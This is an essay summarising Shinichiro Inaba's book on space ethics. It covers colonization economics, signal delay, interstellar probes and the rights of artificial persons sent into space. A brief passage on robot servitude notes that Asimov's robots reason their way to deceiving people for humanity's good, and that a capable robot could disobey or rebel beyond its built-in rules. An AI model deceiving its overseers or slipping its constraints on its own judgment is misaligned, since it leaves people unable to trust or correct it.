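# Shinichiro Inaba's "Introduction to Space Ethics" (2016): space colonies, artificial persons and the human future

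## What the book is and how it argues

*Introduction to Space Ethics* (宇宙倫理学入門) is a 2016 book by the Japanese social philosopher Shinichiro Inaba, published by Nakanishiya. Inaba is a professor at Meiji Gakuin University in Tokyo and had already written two books on science fiction and manga. Space ethics is the branch of applied ethics that studies the moral questions raised by human activity in space. The book concentrates on space colonization, meaning the founding of permanent, self-renewing human communities beyond Earth, as opposed to visits, exploration or mining. Its subtitle, "Does artificial intelligence dream of space colonies?", plays on Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* and hints at how the inquiry moves from settlers to robots with the standing of persons and humans who have altered their own bodies.

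The book's guiding question is what sort of space development, and in particular what sort of human expansion and colonization, could be permissible given the liberal ethics and moral philosophy that people rely on today. The question appears in Hirotsugu Ohba's review, *稲葉振一郎著『宇宙倫理学入門』* (2018), published in a Japanese journal of social ethics. Ohba also quotes page 34 of the book, where Inaba asks more bluntly whether colonization will happen in practice and whether anyone should undertake it.

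The arguments described here come from texts related to the book, mainly Inaba's 2014 paper *宇宙倫理・ロボット倫理・ヒューマン・エンハンスメント倫理の交差点* ("The Intersection of Space Ethics, Robot Ethics and Human Enhancement Ethics"). A lecture, a research group's report and a later essay in English supplement it.

In the 2014 paper, Inaba describes the aim as picturing "permissible" futures, meaning ones that present-day morality could accept, whether or not anyone should want them. Colonization could therefore be permissible and still be a bad choice. The paper provisionally takes roughly this view of colonization by people who mean to keep the bodies they have, and suggests they would do better to stop at research and resource extraction.

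### The seven chapters

According to Ohba, Inaba declares his support for liberalism in the first chapter. The 2014 paper defines liberalism, in what Inaba calls a very rough sense, as the view that every person has equal basic rights centred on freedom, under the rule of law and a market economy. This definition is broad enough to include most parties in a present-day democracy. It leaves open how much a state should tax or redistribute, and Inaba's argument does not depend on settling that question.

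Chapter 2 considers space colonies, and chapter 3 considers what colonizing space would mean. A space colony is any permanent settlement beyond Earth, whether a built structure, a hollowed asteroid, or a domed or buried city on another body. Chapter 4 covers interstellar flight. The 2014 paper treats this as a separate problem from settling the solar system because, at achievable speeds, even a nearby star is centuries away. Either several generations would live and die on board, or the travellers would have to be something other than present-day humans.

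This leads to chapter 5, on robots. Ohba's summary uses two adjectives for them, "autonomous" and "personal", which mean different things. An autonomous robot judges and acts without human control. It may do so only at the level of a sheepdog, a comparison Inaba made in 2014, in which case it is no more a person than the dog is. A personal robot is one that people cannot help treating as a person, and questions of rights and consent arise only for this kind.

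Chapter 6 surveys current science fiction about space. Inaba (2023), in *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, describes the chapter as covering the history of the genre's themes and their implications for space ethics. The central theme, in that essay as in the 2014 paper, is the posthuman, a descendant or successor of humanity so altered that it no longer counts as human in today's sense. The term covers machines, software and genetically redesigned bodies. Inaba distinguishes the posthuman from an older stock figure, the telepathic mutant superman, which grew out of popular Darwinism and the spiritualist fashion of the late nineteenth century. Posthuman fiction drops the telepathy. It treats living things as naturally occurring robots and robots as artificial living things, so altered humans and thinking machines, once separate subjects, become a single subject.

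Chapter 7 returns to liberalism, which Inaba's 2014 paper had given him reason to revisit. In that paper, he argues that space development would place a much smaller human and social burden on a society where unaltered humans, altered humans and personal robots already lived side by side. He notes that whether such a society could grow out of a liberal order needs separate treatment.

Ohba describes the book as a flight from Earth to distant space, and from the near future to the far future, that returns to the present in the last two chapters. The range of subjects is narrow for an "introduction", and Ohba suggests that "the ethics of space colonization" would be a more accurate title. Inaba had used almost exactly that title for a talk the year before.

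### Kyoto, 2013 to 2016

The talk belonged to a small movement at Kyoto University. In April 2013 the astrophysicist Hiroaki Isobe (2013), in *宇宙と人文・社会科学、そして倫理学への期待*, argued for such a movement to an audience of applied philosophers. Isobe pointed out that the life sciences had a tradition of research on their ethical, legal and social consequences, while space had almost none outside space law, because military logic had governed it until then.

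Kyoto had founded an interdisciplinary space research unit in 2008, and Isobe recruited two ethicists to it, Masahiko Mizutani and Tetsuji Iseda. The field in Japan is usually dated from their joint lecture at the unit's symposium in February 2013. The fullest record of what followed is *宇宙倫理学研究会* ("The Space Ethics Research Group"), a report published by JAXA, the Japanese space agency. Makoto Kureha, Iseda and seven colleagues, including Inaba, wrote it. In the report, Mizutani recalls that people generally laughed when they heard the words "space ethics", and that in 2013 he and Iseda jokingly boasted of being among the top five researchers in the world. When the group went through the foreign literature, expecting an established field, it found only a handful of books and journal issues, some of them poorly argued.

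Inaba came to space ethics through bioethics. In December 2013 he gave a talk to a Kyoto bioethics circle under the title he then used for the 2014 paper. On 10 January 2015 he spoke at the space unit's symposium on "the ethics of space colonization", approaching it from robots and posthumanity. In May he lectured to science and engineering students at Kochi University of Technology, and the slides are available as Inaba (2015), *宇宙倫理学の試み* ("An Attempt at Space Ethics"). The research group proper first met that July and had thirteen members by November, including Inaba and Ohba. Both were also co-investigators on the research grant "for establishment of space ethics", which ran from April 2016 to March 2019. Nobutsugu Kanzaki's *Research for establishment of space ethics* reports on that grant. Ohba's review is therefore the work of a colleague, which makes it a good guide to the book's contents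 but also a friendly one.

The 2014 paper starts with colonies and arrives at robots. The Kochi slides are useful because they argue in the opposite direction. There, Inaba started with robots as capable as people and asked what anyone would need them for. One possible answer was deep space, which led him to humans who remodel themselves. The starting point matters little, because space colonization is one route into a larger problem about who counts as human. Someone with no interest in space could reach the same problem by starting with robots.

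### The middle range

For Kureha and colleagues in the Kyoto group, space ethics covers every moral problem that can arise in the relations between humans and space. Their list begins with current problems: debris in orbit, the allocation of orbits and radio frequencies, astronauts' physical and mental health, and the privacy of people whom satellites can watch. It goes on to who may own or exploit land and resources beyond Earth, whether a company may sell tickets for a trip that the passengers will probably not survive, and how to treat alien life, including microbes. Mizutani adds a question of justice and puts it first: why spend so much on space before ending absolute poverty?

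Inaba discusses almost none of this. The 2014 paper places the field's problems between two extremes. At one end are "short-term and practical" problems, which already exist or are foreseeable from present technology and politics, such as arms control in orbit, the use of satellite data, debris and astronauts' health. Law and policy already deal with these. At the other end are "long-term and fundamental" problems, of which the model case is contact with extraterrestrial intelligence. Nobody can say when contact will happen, and it may never happen. Inaba chooses the region between the two, setting aliens aside and asking, mainly by speculation, what theoretical problems arise if humans from Earth move out into space.

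Masashi Takeshita (2024), in *自己紹介&『宇宙・動物・資本主義』へのコメント*, slides for a bookshop event on a later volume of Inaba's dialogues, links the book to a version of this division that uses three English loanwords. Takeshita, a doctoral student at Hokkaido University who works on AI and ethics, uses the terms to sort worries about AI. The concerns of working AI researchers, such as biased algorithms, are "short range" (ショートレンジ). The superintelligences and humanlike robots of the dialogues are "middle and long range" (ミドル・ロングレンジ), a single category on the slide. The slide cites the 2016 book only with a "cf.", so it is evidence that the book has some scheme of this kind, but not of how the book defines it. The 2014 paper is the better guide to what the division means.

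Read that way, the ranges measure how much there is to reason from rather than time. The paper puts permanent human activity across the solar system, which falls in the middle range, several centuries to a thousand years away, if it comes at all. No existing law governs a city inside an asteroid, but we can already argue about the distances, the cost of lifting cargo off a planet and the moral claims of the people involved. We have much less basis for arguing about the intentions of an unknown civilization. The middle range's outer limit is also fairly clear. In 2023, Inaba cites the 2016 book as an example of work that stays with the solar system or, at most, exploration of the nearest stars, and contrasts it with posthumanist speculation about colonizing on far longer timescales.

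The Kyoto group instead divided the field into "near" and "far" problems, and classed the running of colonies, the transformation of humanity and alien contact all as far. Inaba's three-way division is more helpful here, because it separates questions that depend on known constraints from those that depend on a discovery nobody has made. Aliens are not fully set aside, though. In the 2014 paper, the main reason for sending a robot with a human-level mind to another star is that it might meet somebody there.

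### What the case rests on

Inaba opens the 2014 paper by explaining why none of this can be a forecast. A standard scientific method is to describe a system with differential equations and compute its path from a starting state. Inaba argues that this method fails for living and social systems because new elements appear over time and the number of variables grows. A modeller can add a hidden variable to control that growth, but only in hindsight, for things that have already happened. Building it in beforehand would take a god's knowledge, and Inaba describes doing so with the Japanese word for a rigged match. At most, a sober inquiry can survey the "space of possibilities" to see which factors might matter and roughly where they could lead. Science fiction then supplies a vivid picture of one point in that space.

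The conclusions therefore depend on conditions, of which the physical ones are the firmest. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a colony near the Moon could hold a nearly live conversation with Earth, but one in the asteroid belt could not. The book certainly draws on this fact. In 2023 Inaba cited the book for the view that settlers would have to give up most of the convenience of a densely connected information society, and asked who would agree to that.

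The economic and demographic grounds are less certain because they rest on trends that could change. The 2014 paper relies on forecasts that world population will level off during this century or the next, and observes that modern societies use new wealth more to raise living standards than to have extra children. If these trends hold, neither crowding nor new resources will drive masses of people off the planet. Inaba notes that a dramatic lengthening of human life could prevent population from leveling off.

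The paper mostly applies familiar moral principles, such as informed consent and the ban on slavery, to unfamiliar beings. The book seems to go deeper into moral theory. According to Takeshita, it puts forward a moral realism (the view that there are moral facts) in the tradition of the philosophers Donald Davidson and Joseph Heath.

Inaba's argument uses liberalism both as the standard for judging possible futures and as a prediction, and the 2014 paper is explicit about both uses. He expects markets, the rule of law and liberal ideas to remain influential even in a civilization that has spread into space. The discussion is therefore limited to colonization that people choose. This includes settling elsewhere as insurance against a distant catastrophe, but not fleeing one that has struck or is about to. Since nobody is forced to go, the argument depends almost entirely on why people would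 want to, which is why a work of ethics spends so long on shipping costs and birth rates.

The prediction that future societies will be liberal is easier to challenge than the use of liberalism as a standard. The same paper calls it nearly impossible to foresee in any detail how society would develop over the centuries needed to settle the solar system, and the political order is probably no easier to predict. Liberalism can still serve as a standard, because people can judge a future by their own principles whether or not those principles survive into it. Inaba does not assume that liberalism is secure even today. The paper notes that forced labour and forced migration still exist, and a remote outpost that nobody at home can easily inspect or help is a likely place for them to return.

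## Whether people would settle space: the evidence from physics, economics and fiction

Inaba's answer depends on how far from Earth people would settle. In the 2014 paper he considers three zones: orbits around Earth as far out as the Moon, the rest of the solar system, and other stars. For each, he asks what living there would cost and who would be willing to pay.

### Near Earth

Nearly all of today's space activity, and nearly all space law, concerns orbits around Earth. Inaba expects people to keep working there without settling permanently. On that assumption, space law stays close to aviation law, the ethical questions belong to business ethics and global ethics, and the people involved keep the bodies and minds they have now.

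The best-known plan for going further came from the American physicist Gerard K. O'Neill, who proposed in his 1970s book *The High Frontier* to build enormous structures in or near Earth orbit, each with an Earth-like environment inside. Colonists would not have to adapt their bodies, and they would stay close enough to talk to people on Earth. The US space programme once set aside money to study such colonies, according to the Kyoto group's report, but enthusiasm has since died down.

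O'Neill wanted to build space colonies because he thought the population explosion would sooner or later make humanity outgrow Earth's room and resources. Inaba expects population to level off, which would remove this reason, at least for the next century or two. He also considers whether asteroid metals, water and hydrocarbons might attract people to space even if nothing forced them to leave Earth. New land used to attract settlers in this way, and they cleared it and had more children.

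Inaba, citing the economist Oded Galor, argues that this link broke with the demographic transition, the shift from many births and many early deaths to few of both. Parents now have fewer children and spend more on each, which raises productivity and leads to more inventions. An asteroid boom would therefore probably make people richer without increasing the population. On minerals, he cites Bjørn Lomborg's view that better extraction and more efficient use have pushed back the limits people feared in the 1970s. Lomborg is a contested authority, but Inaba needs only the claim that shortages will not soon force people off the planet.

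The demographic premise looks stronger now than when Inaba wrote. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 per cent probability that world population will peak this century, against about 30 per cent a decade earlier, and projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In August 2026 Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick published a much earlier and lower estimate in *Terra Incognita*, a paper on the economics of a shrinking world. According to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, their model puts the peak at 9 billion in 2056, and they find fertility falling in poor countries as well as rich ones. Few projections cover the centuries that settlement would take, though IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes a study by Samir KC that runs to 2300.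 A colony with the same low fertility as the rest of humanity would shrink unless newcomers kept arriving, a difficulty that Inaba does not raise.

### What settlers would give up

With no pressure to leave, settlement depends on finding people who want to go. The drawback Inaba stresses most is the loss of real-time contact with Earth. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a reply would take just over two and a half seconds. The main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, is roughly 10 to 35 light-minutes from Earth, depending on where each body is in its orbit, so a reply would take between twenty minutes and more than an hour.

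In the Kyoto report, Inaba compares life among the asteroids to the time before the telephone, when people far apart relied on letters. He has been less consistent about operating machines remotely. In 2014 he thought that even a delay of seconds would make it impractical, but in the later report he allows for some remote operation at the Moon's distance.

He compares this loss with the history of human migration. Early humans spread over the planet on foot and lost touch with one another. Since the first cities, migration has mostly brought people together. Even imperial colonists usually arrived where people already lived, and drew them into a larger society. An O'Neill colony would continue this trend as a kind of new suburb of Earth, while asteroid colonies would reverse it.

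Slow communication alone does not stop migration, since nineteenth-century emigrants put up with letters that took weeks or months. Inaba's argument also depends on assuming that people who grew up in constant contact would mind losing it, and that nothing as strong as hunger or poverty would drive them to leave. The second assumption repeats the population argument, so the argument from communication can be no stronger than it.

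Some people would count the isolation as a benefit. Inaba cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's "framework" for utopia, in which people are free to found communities on their own ideals and to leave them. A group that wanted cultural as well as material independence might welcome the delay. He thinks jobs in space would have to offer everyone else pay and career prospects good enough to make up for living there. In the Kochi slides, he suggests that crewed flight may end up as an "impractical luxury" even as the use of space grows.

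### Why an asteroid

Inaba thinks that if people did settle beyond the Moon, they would do best to hollow out part of an asteroid and mine the rest. The 2014 paper compares this with building a structure like O'Neill's and with building a domed or underground city on a planet or moon.

A built colony might grow its own food, given imported water and soil, an ecosystem to start from and enough sunlight. It could not produce its own minerals, so it would have to import materials and export expensive finished goods. Its residents would also face steady background radiation from the galaxy and violent bursts from the Sun. The Kyoto report concludes that open space is unfit for a whole lifetime, even if it is suitable for a short stay. Several metres of rock would shield people from the radiation, but a built colony would have to bring that shielding with it.

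Planets and moons have minerals and rock, but their gravity makes them hard to leave. Escape velocity is about 11 kilometres per second from Earth and about 5 from Mars. From an asteroid ten kilometres across, it is around 5 metres per second, roughly the speed of a runner. Inaba calls the planets "gravity wells" and expects settlers there to dig mainly for their own needs, because asteroid miners could ship the same goods far more cheaply. Earth might still export advanced products such as medicines. Asteroid settlers would have to trade too, since some asteroids are rich in metal and others in water and hydrocarbons.

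The argument about gravity is weakest for the Moon. The Kyoto report treats building with lunar material as unrealistic for the same reason as building with material from Earth. Yet lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes only about a twentieth of the energy needed on Earth, which is why O'Neill planned to build with lunar rock. Reusable rockets have also lowered launch prices since 2014. Further price drops would make built colonies more competitive with asteroids, but they would not shorten the signal delay or give anyone a reason to move.

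The inhabitants of an asteroid colony would gradually use up the asteroid they live in. Mining on a planet soon reaches a depth where digging is no longer profitable, but an asteroid can be mined completely. Inaba guesses that this would take between several decades and a few hundred years. The residents would then need another export industry or another asteroid. Even the most practical colony is therefore permanent only in the sense that its people might move from one asteroid to another.

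They could also tow the asteroid close to the Moon before settling it. This would give them more sunlight, cheaper transport and the ability to talk to Earth with little delay, but towing would be enormously expensive. Inaba adds that room is limited because the Earth–Moon system has only five Lagrange points, places where the pull of the two bodies lets an object hold its position relative to both. But the number of points doesn't determine how many colonies would fit, since many objects can circle the same point, though only two of the five are naturally stable. Leaving the asteroid where it is would avoid both the towing and any such limit on the number of colonies. Its inhabitants might also make their own propellant, while ships visiting a colony near Earth would have to carry enough for the trip both ways.

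Such a colony could form without anyone planning it. A large research or mining base could become one as workers stayed longer and began to have children. The crew of an asteroid on its way to the Moon would build living quarters for the journey, and these could grow into a town before the asteroid arrived.

### Three scenarios and a verdict

Inaba sketches three ways space settlement could turn out. In the mildest, nearly everyone stays on Earth and only workers go to space. There may be far more of them than today, and some may spend most of their lives there, but they remain citizens of countries on Earth, and their bases belong to companies, states or international agencies.

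In another scenario, mining bases near the Moon grow into cities of at least tens of thousands of people. These cities would deserve some self-government and might become states, in which case international lawyers would face the hard problem of how to establish territory in space. Signals would still take only seconds to reach Earth, and Inaba expects the inhabitants to remain part of the same civilization, culturally and physically.

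Inaba is troubled by the possibility that large, independent colonies will survive far from Earth. Over hundreds or thousands of years, their people might diverge from everyone else in body as well as in culture, though he does not think this is certain. Colonists depend on artificial surroundings and might control them even more conservatively than people in cities on Earth do, in which case their biology would differ little from that of people on Earth. But if the air, water or microbes in a colony differed too much from Earth's, its people might redesign their bodies to fit. The physicist Freeman Dyson imagined the extreme case, in which plants grow in the vacuum on sunlight and minerals from asteroids or Saturn's rings, and humans live among them. Such humans could not have children with people from Earth, eat their food or breathe their air, so one side would need spacesuits for the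 two to meet in person.

To prevent the split, settlers would have to build and maintain Earth-like conditions wherever they went. Inaba doubts that anyone could raise the money for this, or that it would be well spent. He therefore concludes, provisionally, that people who want to stay roughly as they are should stop at research and mining. The answer could be different for people who did not mind changing.

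The argument from divergence supports only part of the verdict. Inaba himself says that cities near the Moon would leave human bodies much as they are, so the case against them has to rest on expense and lack of motive. His approval of mining also raises a difficulty. In the Kochi slides he says that no resource in space would repay the cost of bringing it back to Earth. If so, most of the customers for asteroid metal would have to be in space already, and the mines would need the growth in space activity they are supposed to pay for. The 2014 paper simply assumes that asteroid resources would more than cover the costs.

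### Other stars

Travel to the stars could not pay for itself even on that assumption. Inaba expects it to bring only knowledge or the satisfaction of an ideal. He thinks a few per cent of the speed of light is achievable, but very much doubts that a ship with people on board could come close to light speed.

A ship travelling at 5 per cent of light speed would take 200 years to reach a star 10 light-years away (the example is not Inaba's). Its first report would take another 10 years to reach Earth, so people there would learn of the ship's arrival 210 years after the launch. Relativity would shorten the trip for the crew, but at this speed by only about three months.

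A crewed ship needs more fuel than a probe of the same mass. A probe that flies past its target burns fuel only to gain speed, and a fixed launcher at home could replace even that fuel. A crew has to stop, and a crew that means to return has to speed up and stop again. These demands multiply because fuel for the later burns is cargo during the earlier ones. Suppose a ship must start at ten times its final mass just to gain speed. If it must also stop, it has to start at a hundred times its final mass. For a return trip the figure is ten thousand, or a thousand if people in the solar system can slow the ship down on its return, which Inaba suggests might be possible.

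The crew would also need supplies for centuries, since even a good recycling system loses some material. Unless someone invents safe hibernation or makes people live about ten times as long, the first crew will die on the way. The vessel would then be a generation ship, in effect an independent travelling colony, and later generations would complete the voyage. Settlers who never intended to return would not need fuel for the journey back.

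Inaba considers the social problem of a generation ship at least as hard as the engineering. Unlike people in a failing asteroid colony, those on the ship cannot ask for help or leave. They must also keep to one purpose for several hundred years, which no society has ever tried to do under such conditions. To avoid the problem, planners would have to greatly extend human lives or use robots. Altering humans is one option among several for a colony near the Sun, but it becomes almost unavoidable for interstellar travel.

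It therefore makes sense to send a small machine first. A probe that carries no people and does not return could be light enough for a launcher to accelerate it close to light speed. It would have to make its own decisions, because a reply from Earth would take years to arrive. How much of a mind it needs depends on what it might encounter, and whether to build an artificial person for the task is a moral question as well as a technical one.

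### Novels as evidence

Inaba uses fiction to picture one possible future vividly. He calls this "science fiction prototyping", a term he borrows from Brian David Johnson, who writes about using stories in product development. Inaba says a good novel can give readers a feeling for the range of possibilities around the future it depicts, though reading a novel as a prediction is mostly futile.

Inaba also treats changes in the genre as a sign of what writers have learned. In older stories, ships flew faster than light, so people with ordinary lifespans could cross the galaxy and meet aliens with minds much like their own. In the 2023 essay, he writes that such stories became harder to write seriously. Known physics rules out such speeds, searches for alien signals have found nothing, and radiation and weightlessness have proved harder on the body than people once thought. He cites Marina Benjamin's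 book *Rocket Dreams*, which argues that virtual reality has been replacing outer space as popular culture's imaginary frontier. Even *Star Trek* began to set many episodes in the ship's simulator.

Writers who still depict interstellar travel tend to make the travellers something other than ordinary humans. Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) has three kinds of people: "fleshers", who have biological bodies, many of them genetically altered; "gleisners", who are minds in robot bodies; and "citizens", who are software living in simulated cities called polises. A burst of gamma rays hits Earth, and only the fleshers suffer catastrophic harm. Since known physics could not have predicted the burst, the citizens set out to learn why it happened. They send out a thousand ships, each carrying a copy of an entire polis, and the citizens aboard sleep until an automatic pilot finds something worth waking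 them for.

In Stephen Baxter's *The Time Ships* (1995), a sequel to H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, humanity's descendants colonize the whole galaxy over millions of years with robot ships that build copies of themselves. Nobody with a body like ours is left, and shells built to capture starlight surround every star, so the night sky is dark.

These crews avoid most of the difficulties of a generation ship. They need no food or air, and Inaba reckons that their ship could weigh about as much as one living person. Travellers who wanted to go home could transmit themselves, so the ship would need no fuel for the return. A laser at the launch site could push the ship by a sail, so it would not need an engine.

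It is less clear how much the novels prove. The trend away from stories about humans who explore in spaceships and meet aliens seems real, and a critic in the magazine Strange Horizons also sees it in written science fiction. But Inaba knows of exceptions, including Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy and Andy Weir's *The Martian*, though he considers Weir's book closer to a realistic thriller than to typical science fiction. More importantly, the novelists had read the same science as Inaba, so their agreement with the physics doesn't independently confirm it, and they could all be wrong together. Egan also assumes that a mind can run as software and survive copying, and his story provides no evidence that this is possible.

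Fiction is more useful to Inaba when he reasons from the details of a story. In an appendix to the 2014 paper, he compares *Diaspora* with Egan's earlier *Permutation City* (1994), in which software copies of dead people pay for computing time out of their old investments. When computing becomes expensive, the poorer copies have to slow down or stop, and even the richest run at less than a tenth of normal human speed. In *Diaspora* the citizens think far faster than fleshers and need nothing from them. Inaba asks what would happen between these two stages. He argues that once the copies could keep pace with the living, they could support themselves by processing information, operating robots in dangerous places or playing characters in virtual theme parks, while people with bodies went on building and repairing the computers. He then considers a later time when artificial people outnumber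 and outperform natural ones. Economists hold that even someone who is worse at everything can gain by trading whatever they are least bad at. Inaba ends the appendix by asking what natural humans would be least bad at, but does not answer.

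## Whether persons may be made or altered for space

Inaba's argument about robots starts from a probe that nobody can steer. He develops it at length in the 2014 paper, but it reduces to five steps:

1. A probe at another star is too far away for people on Earth to guide. Engineers could program the approach in advance, and perhaps the landing, but exploring the surface calls for judgement on the spot.
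2. If the probe meets intelligent beings, it will need the judgement of a human. Astronomers could detect a civilization that uses radio from light-years away, but probably not one that has yet to industrialize. A probe keeping its distance could report such a find and wait years or decades for instructions. Once it has landed and made contact, it can no longer wait.
3. A mind of that kind develops only in company. Inaba relies here on research into "social intelligence", and infers that the robot must live among people and needs a body they can live with.
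4. If people cannot help treating the finished machine as a person, it has a person's rights. Inaba calls it an "artificial person" (人工人), as opposed to a "natural person" (自然人), who is a biological human.
5. Its makers therefore may not produce it for a particular mission and force it to go.

The need for explorers, then, does not justify making them. Inaba's objection is based on rights, not on the price being too high. Either nobody may restrict a person's rights at all, or anyone who does so owes compensation, which must be included in the cost of the mission from the start.

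The second step matters only to explorers who expect to meet intelligent life. Inaba thinks such a meeting is unlikely, since there is very probably no radio-using civilization within a few dozen light-years. An ordinary probe could still study stars and planets. In the Kochi slides, he would send a probe to look for intelligent life only if observers on Earth had already found a strong candidate.

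The third step creates a practical problem, because a body suited to human company may be useless on an alien planet. Inaba thinks it would be seriously wrong to give a humanlike mind to something that could never join human society. He finds a solution in Naoki Urasawa's manga *PLUTO*, where fighting robots have a second, humanlike body for daily life. A robot's mind might move between bodies, or run on a network and operate them remotely, so it could grow up in one body and explore in another.

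Inaba saw no reason in principle why such a mind could not be built, but he left open whether anyone can build one. As of 2026, AI agents can complete long software tasks with little supervision, and they learned to converse without a childhood among people. Their moral status remains unsettled. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects that in twenty years we will still not know what gives a being moral standing or how to tell whether an AI has it.

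That uncertainty makes the fourth step the most doubtful. Inaba lets people's reactions decide who counts as a person, but people could disagree, or warm to a machine that feels nothing and ignore one that suffers. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, take consciousness, or at least the potential for it, to be necessary for humanlike rights. They point out that mistakes in either direction could be terrible. Rescuers might let five people die in a fire to save six robots that turn out to be unconscious, or owners might enslave beings who matter as much as they do. They advise against building AIs when it is unclear whether those AIs would have the same moral standing as humans.

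### Raising a robot like a child

Inaba asks who would pay for a robot that is clearly a person. People may buy tools, and they may buy pets if they treat them decently, but buying a person is slavery. A manufacturer could free each robot on completion, but would then have no way to recover the cost. The problem is more serious for mass-produced robots than for prototypes, because developers would raise prototypes with care and society would presumably share the expense.

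Inaba's solution is to treat the robot like a child. Parents may encourage a child to support them in old age or take over the family business, but they may not force the child to. Similarly, a maker could keep a robot for a limited time on condition that it later goes free. Inaba compares the robot to an indentured servant, who works for a master for a fixed term. Anyone who wanted to send the robot into space would need its informed consent and would have to pay it enough to make it want to go.

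The appendix to the 2014 paper sets harsher terms. The owner may demand work until the investment has paid off. After that, the owner should release any robot that wants its freedom and is fit for it, and the two can sign an ordinary employment contract if they wish to continue. Inaba also uses the term "debt slave" here.

His reasons are largely practical. A robot that can take over complicated work has to judge for itself, so it can also disobey, run away or rebel. Built-in rules would not bind it absolutely, because it would keep learning. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics forbid robots to harm people, but his robots work out a higher law that lets them deceive people for humanity's good. Inaba thinks his scheme would be stable only if robots demanded their rights, and even then he expects them to suffer crueller abuse than human servants and slaves have.

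The appendix's terms are hard to reconcile with liberalism. A child comes of age whether or not the parents have recovered their costs, but a robot whose work sold badly would stay bound for longer. The robot would also be paying for its own manufacture, a debt it never agreed to, whereas an indentured emigrant had, at least in principle, signed a contract. The 1956 United Nations convention on practices similar to slavery condemns debt bondage if the work does not count towards the debt, or if its length and nature have no defined limit. The robot's work would count, but Inaba's sketch sets no limit in years.

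The difficulty would remain even if the owner were kind. A 2022 essay in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine draws on neo-republican political theory to examine what is wrong with servitude under a wholly benevolent master. Neo-republicans hold that people who live at another's mercy are unfree even if that person never abuses the power.

The manufacturer may instead owe a debt to the artificial person. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that people would probably owe extra duties to an AI of human standing because they had brought it into existence. If so, only the child version of Inaba's scheme is acceptable, with a release date that does not depend on profit. The manufacturer might then never recover the cost, and someone else would have to bear it.

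The Kyoto report describes a 1988 article by F. C. Young about workers in company-run space colonies, who cannot freely leave if the company controls the ships. Young proposes guaranteeing them regular visits to Earth and passage home when they retire. Another star is too far away for any employer to offer this, so a robot sent there would have to be free before launch.

### Volunteers and designed wishes

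In the Kochi slides, Inaba argues that a human may volunteer for a mission with no return, because a few of the many people who already exist are eccentric enough to sign up for something suicidal and can take responsibility for the choice. A robot built for the mission has had no other life to choose. Inaba calls it a paradox that people should have to take more care over robots than over humans. He explains it by the robot's position as a ward, which he likens to that of a child, a slave, a pet or a farm animal. Robots would still make better explorers, since engineers can adapt them much further, but they too would have to volunteer.

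Engineers might try to avoid this problem by building a robot that wants to go. Inaba does not discuss this option in the paper or the slides, but other philosophers have argued about it at length.

*Designing People to Serve* (Petersen 2011) is the best-known defence of designing willing servants. Petersen imagines a machine that makes people to order, including a person who loves doing laundry. Everybody starts life with desires they did not choose, and he sees no reason why a desire from evolution should be freer than one from an engineer. If evolution produced people with an inborn passion for mathematics, he argues, it would be odd to call them free and an exact copy from the machine unfree. He also argues that the maker has not harmed the laundry lover, who would not have existed under any other design. Petersen adds that a robot that reasons its way out of wanting to do laundry must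 be allowed to stop.

Even this defence does not cover a suicide mission. Petersen says it would be wrong to design a person to crave tasks that would endanger them, and he admits he still feels that something may be wrong with the permissible cases too. His argument might, however, cover a robot that could expect a long and contented life at another star.

Schwitzgebel and Garza test the idea with a case very close to Inaba's. Sun Probe is conscious and intelligent, and from its first moment it wants to dive into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission. It dies in ecstasy, believing that it chose freely. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, becomes a solar scientist and eventually makes the same dive. By then the two may be identical except for their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza find Sun Probe the hardest of their cases and see something beautiful in it, but conclude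 that only Second Probe had a proper chance to make its values its own.

The dispute is over whether the way a wish arose can make it less free, even when the present state of mind is much the same. Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) that it can. He borrows a story about Ann, a hard-working student, and Beth, an easygoing one whom the dean hypnotizes into becoming like Ann. The two now think alike, but only Ann seems to govern herself. Bales holds that makers impair a being's autonomy when they choose its desires to suit themselves, even if it is happy and free to leave.

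Hypnosis is an imperfect comparison because it overwrites desires Beth already had, and a new robot has none. Petersen suspects that people object to designed desires because they confuse design with brainwashing. Bales answers that existing in order to serve as somebody's tool is a problem in itself.

Inaba objects that a purpose-built robot has had no choice of life, which puts him closer to Schwitzgebel, Garza and Bales than to Petersen. His child model can meet their objection, but only if the robot could come to want a different life as it grew up. Explorers would then be expensive, because a company might raise a dozen robots and find that none of them wanted to leave.

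### Altered humans and children born on board

Building a person for deep space raises almost the same moral problem as altering a human for it. In the 2014 paper, Inaba says that even a simple utilitarian form of liberalism requires informed consent before altering anyone already alive. He says altering people genetically before birth would be far harder to justify, if it could be justified at all. He does not explain why, but the comparison with robots suggests that it is because the child cannot consent beforehand and will have to live in a body that others chose for a job.

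Petersen's point about the laundry lover is somewhat persuasive here. If planners select one embryo instead of another, the resulting child cannot complain of having lost a different life. The point is weaker if they modify an embryo that already exists, because that child might have grown up unaltered.

Even if settlers consented, altering them might cost no less than building them earthlike surroundings, because a body suited to deep space may fit badly into ordinary society and they would need compensation for this. In the Kochi slides, Inaba suggests that people would adapt themselves permanently to deep space only if they could no longer live in ordinary society, or wanted to survive even if that meant leaving it. Consent given under such pressure does little to justify the alteration.

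The British ethicist Tony Milligan raises a related objection to generation ships in the 2015 book *Nobody Owns the Moon*. According to the Kyoto report's summary, a duty to prolong humanity's existence could be a reason to plan a move to other planets, since Earth will eventually become uninhabitable. But some people would be born and die on the ship, without having chosen to board and without ever enjoying life at the destination. Milligan considers it most important whether the descendants would have good enough lives.

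This test differs from consent, because a ship on which everyone lived well might pass it even though nobody born there had agreed to go. Inaba's rule for robots seems to count more strongly against the ship, because the planners need children to finish the voyage and give them no way out. Other children don't choose the circumstances they are born into either, but most of them can leave later. Yet in 2014 Inaba treats the generation ship as a problem of engineering and of keeping a society together, and never applies the rule to its children.

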